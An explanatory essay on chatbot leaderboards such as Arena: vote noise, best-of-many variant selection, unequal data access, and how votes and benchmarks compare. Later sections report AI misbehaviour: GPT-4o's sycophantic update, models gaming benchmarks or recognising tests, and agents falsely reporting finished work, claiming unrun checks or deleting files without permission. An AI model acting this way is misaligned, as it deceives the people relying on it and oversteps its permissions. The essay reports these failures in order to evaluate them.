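The size of a standard deviation depends on the number of votes. For $n$ votes against equally strong opponents, Singh and colleagues calculate it as

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{points}$$

The table gives the expected bonus for the best of 27 identical copies and the win rate that bonus would predict against another copy of the same model.

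| Votes for each copy | Standard deviation | Expected bonus | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 points | 40 points | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points | 53.2% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points | 51.8% |
| 30,000 | 2.0 points | 4 points | 50.6% |

The bonus is therefore substantial only when scores are noisy. Singh and colleagues put it at 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, using a formula that gives an upper bound. The exact factor gives 14 points and LMArena's own estimate was about 11, so the two sides hardly disagree about this case.

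LMArena argued that fresh votes remove the bonus, which is true when the variants are identical. The winner's early luck does not carry over to new votes, so its score moves back towards the true value. If the site pools old and new votes, a 13-point bonus from 3,000 votes falls to about six points after 3,000 more and to about one point after 27,000 more. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. With the old votes still included, about eight of the 13 points would remain after those 2,000 votes.

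Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. Chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have moved up several places without improving the model.

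### Variants that voters really prefer

Real variants usually differ, because developers change the training data or settings between them. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the expected advantage of the best of $N$ over the average variant becomes

$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If 27 variants each receive 3,000 votes and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's. On average, about 38 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and the other four are luck. If the winner were tested again with new votes, its expected lead over the average variant would therefore be about 38 points.

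The size of the real differences between variants is an open question. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. LMArena objected that they had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that their plot of the simulation used no Arena data. The paper's real example is a pair of Aya-Vision-32B variants that scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it was probably not all chance, but one pair cannot show how much variants usually differ.

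LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers serve the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable defence for someone choosing a pleasant assistant.

A model can win more votes without becoming more capable, for example by answering in a warmer tone. Collecting new votes reveals whether a variant's high score was due to luck, but not whether voters prefer the variant for the content of its answers or for their style.

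A developer can raise the true score of every variant it tests, without relying on luck, by training the model on past votes or on a predictor of them. The published comparisons suggest that Meta tuned Maverick's experimental version this way, since random errors in the vote count would not have made its answers longer or added emoticons.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

Arena also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives the prompts visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 models they classed as open-weight had together received an estimated 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, which have more permissive licences, had received 8.9%.

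LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and put it at 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Singh and colleagues' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Even under the broader definition, which covers 124 of the 243 models studied, the average open model received about 60% as much data as the average commercial one.

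Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the comparisons that Singh and colleagues collected, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. These daily samples contained only 100 to 200 comparisons, so the percentages are rough. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

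Open models also disappeared from the comparisons more often. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to about 89% of open models and 80% of commercial ones. Removing models early can distort scores because visitors' requests change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that left early would have had less chance to benefit. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena committed to publishing a list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the ranking from July.

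### Training on Arena data

To find out how useful such data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one of Cohere's 7B base models three times, keeping the amount of training the same but varying how much of the data came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
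|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model trained on 70% Arena data tied with Llama 3.1 8B, but its MMLU score was slightly lower than when it was trained without Arena data. A developer who published only the win rates could have claimed that the model had caught up with Llama.

The paper's abstract describes the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena fairly objected that this is weak evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the model had overfitted to Arena is also stronger than their evidence supports. ArenaHard includes prompts that call for problem-solving and specialist knowledge, so the model may have gained some skills that MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't measure. Coding and mathematics scores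 for the same three versions would have helped to show whether it did.

Developers can also prepare for some of the prompts. Of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Most prompts were new, but recent data still gives a developer a good idea of what visitors will ask next month.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI had a related problem with its own users in the same month. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It had begun withdrawing the update by 28 April because the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

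OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

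OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. A small group of users also seemed to like it in a trial, which can measure both button presses and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

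This was a commercial model, and nobody was using the feedback to rank it against a competitor. The case is still relevant because OpenAI had approval from real users, the kind of evidence developers of open assistants have often relied on, and it did not reveal the problem. Neither did capability tests, and OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that flattery does not reliably win individual comparisons. But its effects may become clearer over longer use. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

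### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without any tuning, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry scores to check that the order has changed.

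Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

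Huang and colleagues applied the same test to other sets of votes and to sports results:

| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

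Huang and colleagues suggested that the MT-bench ranking was harder to change because experts judged the answers to its 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models. The gap between the top two may matter more than the quality of the votes, since their order is easy to reverse when their scores are almost equal. Rankings based on basketball results, which don't depend on anyone's taste, were easier to change than most of the chatbot rankings.

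This test is also a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the two models that swapped places were versions of the same product. The finding is a good reason to ignore a claim that an open assistant has overtaken a commercial one by a point or two. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that voters like the two about equally, because close scores make the order fragile. Other researchers have shown that people who deliberately cast misleading votes can also change the top ranks.

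### Arena's rules and rankings in 2026

Arena has since made a repeat of the Maverick case harder. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the pre-release and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena treats pre-release scores as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

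Developers may still test several anonymous variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results with them privately. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three, but the policy requires neither. It also doesn't stop a developer from tuning the public version to please voters.

A smaller change concerns system prompts. The April policy let developers choose the system prompt for the test of a public model. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that sentence. The system prompt can affect results considerably, as it did in Meta's 2023 comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT.

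Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June. Arena sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users, which help developers learn what voters like. These sales give Arena a financial interest in good relations with companies whose models it ranks, though that is not evidence that it has altered any ranking.

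The differences at the top remain small. In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 from about 27,000 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 from about 72,000. By mid-November, IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led another Gemini model by 1526 to 1522. A four-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.6% for the higher-rated model.

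GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, ranked 28th that week with 1482 points, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It was 44 points behind the leader, so it should win about 44% of comparisons between the two. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 27 moderately different variants gave a 42-point advantage, which would close almost all of that gap.

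## What capability benchmarks add and what they miss

Tuning a model for voters would matter less if vote scores still tracked capability. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing how votes and benchmarks rank the same models. The two rankings mostly agree across a wide range of models, but they agree much less often about which of two similar models is better. A claim that an open assistant matches a commercial one depends on this kind of close comparison.

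### Rankings that mostly agree

*RSI Arena* compared human ratings of ten models with several other measures of the same models. With so few models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the human rating |
|---|---|
| WildBench (a model judge rates chat answers) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (a model judge rates chat answers) | 0.85 |
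| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of the model's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.77 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning problems) | 0.75 |
| Overall progress on benchmarks | 0.73 |

WildBench and Arena-Hard measure preference, so their close agreement with the human votes is unsurprising. The three tests with right answers also agree well with the votes, but the length of a model's answers predicts its human ranking about as well as its GPQA score does.

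Reasoning for longer before a short answer can also raise a model's benchmark score while lowering its human rating. One of the ten models wrote long reasoning that voters could not see. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the length limit and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

If style control removed only bias, it should bring votes closer to benchmarks. In *RSI Arena*, style control left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.72. *What Wins a Vote?* compared rankings from the French site Compar:IA with seven capability benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven. These seven results are not independent, because they share the same votes and many of the same models, but they are consistent with such adjustments also removing some real quality.

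Agreement also depends on which benchmark researchers choose. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), votes on answers in Basque correlated above 0.80 with Basque benchmarks but, on average, not at all with Spanish ones. The correlation was strongest for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people compared models' answers to 47 questions in Estonian, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 with the models' scores on exam questions. The raters still preferred Google's open Gemma 2 27B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers.

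Some of the published evidence that benchmarks agree with human ratings comes from very few models. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025) compared 160 benchmarks with 55 kinds of human rating and found that most correlations were high, but it covered only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if the benchmarks were unrelated to human ratings, about seven of the 160 would match any given human ranking exactly by chance.

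Benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The votes in *RSI Arena* agreed with benchmarks about as well as benchmarks usually agree with each other, although the two analyses used different models.

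### A high correlation and two close models

Epoch AI warns that the range of models affects these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Arena's range is also wide. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 200 Arena models with scores from 953 to 1528. The top model should beat the bottom one 96% of the time, and most measures of quality would rank the two correctly.

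Eight invented models show how this can hide disagreement:

| Model | Vote score | Score on a test with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 20% |
| B | 1080 | 30% |
| C | 1160 | 40% |
| D | 1240 | 50% |
| E | 1320 | 60% |
| F | 1400 | 74% |
| G | 1405 | 70% |
| H | 1410 | 66% |

The rank correlation is 0.90, yet the votes reverse the test's order for the top three. Suppose the developer of E, an open assistant, tunes it to please voters, raising its vote score to 1407 without improving its test score. E now ranks second by votes but still fourth on the test. The correlation across all eight models falls only to 0.79, which is higher than most of the published figures, so the mismatch in E's ranks can't be detected from the correlation alone.

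A formula makes the effect of range clearer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of capability across the models. Suppose that vote scores and test scores each differ from capability by an unrelated amount with standard deviation $\delta$, all on the same scale. The correlation between the two scores is then

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \delta^2}$$

If $\delta$ is 30 points and the models vary widely, with $s$ at 100 points, the correlation is 0.92. Among close rivals, with $s$ at 15 points, it is 0.20. If all these quantities are normally distributed, votes and the test will rank two randomly chosen models in the same order 87% of the time in the wide group and 56% of the time in the narrow one. Collecting more votes will reduce only the part of $\delta$ that comes from chance. The rest comes from qualities that only the voters reward or only the test measures.

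*RehearsalBench* (2026) asked models to predict what would happen when a company changed something, and scored them on changes that real companies had made. LMArena's ranking put 60% of 55 pairs of models in the right order, and ranking the models by price got 67% of pairs right. Guessing would get 50%, and with only 11 or 12 models, neither figure is clearly better than that. The benchmark built for this purpose had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the results on real changes, though this fell to 0.73 without two changes at American banks. The researchers decided on the LMArena comparison after seeing which models it listed. It is also a demanding test of the votes, because few Arena visitors ask for business forecasts.

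Rankings also often disagree when researchers compare only a few models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked models on multi-turn conversations in European languages and compared the order of five of them with other rankings. Its ranking agreed with LMArena's on eight of the ten pairs of models, with GPQA Diamond's on seven, and on only five with that of BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive because five models are too few for a significant result.

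### What a right answer adds

Benchmarks have an answer key, which most raters lack. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) showed how much a reference answer helps a judge, although the judge was GPT-4 and not a person. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases when grading answers to mathematics questions, but in only three when it first solved each problem on its own and was shown that solution while grading. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading had misled it. A person who reads a fluent wrong solution before attempting the problem may make the same mistake.

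Test writers can also fill a benchmark with hard questions, so that easy ones don't make a model's deficit look smaller, as they did in the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard prompts.

Benchmarks also separate skills that an overall win rate combines. A preference study can do this too if the organisers choose the questions. Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, and they calculated how often six models beat one another in each:

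| Category | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Science and engineering | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Coding | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.1% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 63.8% |

The open assistant Vicuna came within about six points of GPT-3.5 on general knowledge but scored 46 points lower in mathematics. Someone who had only asked both models about history or biology would have had little reason to expect such a large gap in mathematics.

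*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used results from many tests to estimate eight underlying skills. For the 13 models that also had Arena scores, the average of the eight skills correlated with those scores, but models with similar Arena scores could have different strengths. Skills such as understanding long documents affected the votes only when voters wrote prompts that needed them. The researchers attributed this to the selection of prompts, not to voters failing to notice the skills.

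### GLM-5.3 by votes and by finished tasks

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, ranked 28th on Arena in November 2026, tied with Claude Opus 4.8 in the votes. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, tested both models on its coding benchmark that August, and each completed 50 of 63 runs. The benchmark result supports the tie in votes, but with so few runs, the 95% margin on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way.

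Claude Opus 5 failed five of its 58 runs on the same benchmark, while GLM-5.3 failed 13. Yet no model led GLM-5.3 by more than 44 points in the November votes, so GLM-5.3 should win at least 44% of comparisons with any other model on the list, including Opus 5.

These results are compatible even if raters notice every mistake. If one model fails 13 of 63 tasks and the other fails five, the earlier formula for missed errors gives the weaker model a win rate of 43.7% when raters catch every error, because both models succeed on most tasks and raters then choose by taste. The close match with 44% is a coincidence, since Arena's visitors mostly don't ask for Rails code. Even with a win rate this close to half, a company whose staff must repair each failed task would have 2.6 times as many repairs with the weaker model.

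Harder tests can separate open and commercial models further, as the search for known errors in research papers did with GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Test scores that mislead

A model can do well on benchmarks and be a poor assistant. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers on MT-bench out of ten and compared the results with MMLU scores. LMSYS fine-tuned the base model LLaMA to make Vicuna.

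| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |

LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B have almost the same MMLU score, but only Vicuna-7B is useful in conversation. A version of Vicuna-7B trained on only about 3,000 conversations has almost the same MT-bench score as the fully trained version, although its MMLU score is ten points lower. Those conversations were enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly, and the rest of the data raised its MMLU score. Because each benchmark missed a difference that showed up on the other, Zheng and colleagues proposed evaluating assistants with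 both kinds of test, one for core capabilities and one for preference.

Benchmark scores can be wrong even about the capability they are supposed to measure. If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers. A model that can solve half of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them will score 60%, because it gets the memorised fifth and half of the rest right. If developers of open models tune harder for public tests than commercial developers do, the scores will understate the gap between open and commercial models.

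A test also stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose index appeared in the Llama 4 case, replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder ones based on business tasks. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 51 on the new version. Replacing tests makes differences between models visible again, but it also makes scores from different years hard to compare.

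The people running a test make choices that affect the result. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of three points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts. A ten-point difference could create or remove a near tie between two models, much as Meta's choice of system prompt did in the votes for Llama 2-Chat.

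A score can also depend partly on the software around a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% in July 2026 on the public demo of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game and can have a separate builder write a working program of the game's rules. The result shows what a model can do with that help, which may be more than it can do alone. Such effects vary in size. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and the software that runs them, and found that the choice of software could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

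Models can also gain points by exploiting the scoring. A coding agent might write a program that returns the values the tests expect without solving the problem. IT之家 reported in October 2026 that AI developers had found their models getting high scores by exploiting a benchmark's rules without the matching ability. In its funding announcement that month, Arena argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model can detect that it is being tested. Arena sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this argument. Its own site has the same problem, because visitors like to try well-known trick questions that a model could recognise as tests.

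### Work without an answer key

The best argument for preference ratings is that many requests have no right answer. Zheng and colleagues called preferences a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation. If people consistently prefer one model's wedding toasts, a maths test can't show that they are wrong. Ruby on Rails started reporting more subjective impressions of models alongside its coding results. It asked whether readers preferred Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 despite its lower score, and called this the kind of thing "that pass rates can't see".

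Judges can score each answer separately against a list of criteria instead of choosing the better of two answers. *Before the Action* (2026) used both methods to evaluate hypotheses that models had proposed in fields such as financial analysis. When judges used the criteria, all the average scores fell within a one-point range, and almost all were above 4.0. In pairwise comparisons, the same entries were several hundred points apart. The researchers recommended pairwise comparisons for ranking models and the criteria for diagnosing their weaknesses.

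Pairwise comparisons produce a wider spread whenever judges consistently favour one entry, whatever their reason, so spread alone doesn't show that a ranking is valid. In the same study, the reference entry ranked first on the criteria and eighth in the comparisons, while the top three entries in the comparisons each ranked three places lower on the criteria. If the reference was as good as a reference should be, the criteria were more accurate at the top of the ranking, even though they separated the other entries poorly.

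Many requests also combine taste with fact. A travel plan can be pleasant to read but send the traveller to a museum that has closed. Arena examined about 130,000 comparisons from its text ranking and found that in 76% of them, at least one answer made a claim that could be looked up on the web. For these requests, preference ratings can fairly measure how well a model writes but miss factual errors.

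### Votes combined with fact checks

In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. A program splits each answer into individual claims and drops opinions and anything else that can't be checked online. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against claims it has already verified.

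Each comparison then gets a second result, based on facts alone. If the claims in answers A and B have average probabilities $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ of being true, A's share of the factual win is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/T}}$$

The constant $T$ sets how strongly a given difference counts. Arena chose it so that the factual results vary about as much as the votes. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false, so the other answer is not penalized for making none.

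Finally, Arena fits one score per model to both sets of results. Fitting means minimising a loss, a number that is smaller when the scores predict the results better:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

A small extra term keeps the scores stable. The weight $w$ is 25% by default, and users have to turn on the combined ranking. A model can't reach the top by saying almost nothing, because it would lose votes, or by pleasing people with false claims, because it would score poorly on facts.

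About 87% of the checked claims in ordinary chat were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If mistakes were independent, an answer with five claims would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim. Mistakes probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more answers without any. Claims about law and government were the least accurate, and those about mathematics were among the most accurate.

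Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factual scores. Most open models fell as Arena gave more weight to facts, apart from Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan. An open model that ties with a commercial one in the votes may therefore be less accurate, but this depends on the commercial model, since OpenAI's and Grok's models held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell.

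The fact-checker is itself an AI system, and it checks only claims that can be confirmed on the web. It does not test whether a program works or a plan makes sense. The prompts also come from visitors and are often easy. But unlike style control, the fact-checker looks for errors that voters may not have noticed.

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the launch in late July of AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of votes. The reward models predict what voters would prefer, so they can save time but will repeat voters' blind spots.

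### Whole tasks in Agent Mode

Arena's Agent Mode, launched in June 2026, does away with the pairwise comparison. A user brings a job, such as debugging a program or preparing a document, and one randomly chosen model carries it out with tools. In one week, people gave it 160,480 tasks. In *Agent Arena*, Arena (2026) describes the five signals it first used to measure the results:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
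- whether the user's messages contained more praise or more complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Because chance decides which model gets which user, a difference in average results should come from the models and not from who used them. If $\bar Y_m$ is the average result for model $m$ on one signal and there are $M$ models, the model's estimated effect is

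$$\text{net improvement} = \bar Y_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \bar Y_j$$

If users confirm success on 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 60%, that model's net improvement on the signal is 10 points. Arena averages the signals and gives recent sessions more weight.

Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra at +15.15%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, both available under the permissive MIT licence, are at +5.13% and +3.74%, well below the leaders but above GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at +2.86%. DeepSeek's model costs $0.19 per task, against $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a user with simple tasks might sensibly choose it despite its lower score.

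Users may still judge the result without checking the work. Arena noticed that agents sometimes claim to have finished a job when they have left part of it undone, which it calls bluffing. If users believe the claim, they may mark the task as a success. But the computer records failed commands and invented tools whether or not the user notices them.

Even recorded events need a sensible scoring rule. Arena changed two of its signals that autumn. Its measure of how well agents respond to corrections had given models more chances to pass if they made more mistakes, and no credit for getting things right the first time. Its measure of command errors had counted only sessions in which something went wrong, so a model that never made an error got no credit. Many models changed rank after the second revision.

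The separate signals also help explain an overall lead. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,487 and led by 107 points. On task completion alone, it came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the top three models were within 12 points of each other, so most of its overall lead must have come from the other signals, such as praise from users and reliable use of commands. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took the first 15 places on the index, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 1,127.

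### False reports of finished work

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts three kinds of failure in agents' work: acting without permission, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is done, which Arena calls deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer models did better, but even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed checks they hadn't made.

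These failures are hard to catch by comparing finished answers. If an agent reports that it tested a program and all the tests passed, a rater who sees only the answer will probably prefer it to an admission that the tests haven't been run. An evaluator can check whether the agent ran any tests by reading the session record, which lists every command it ran.
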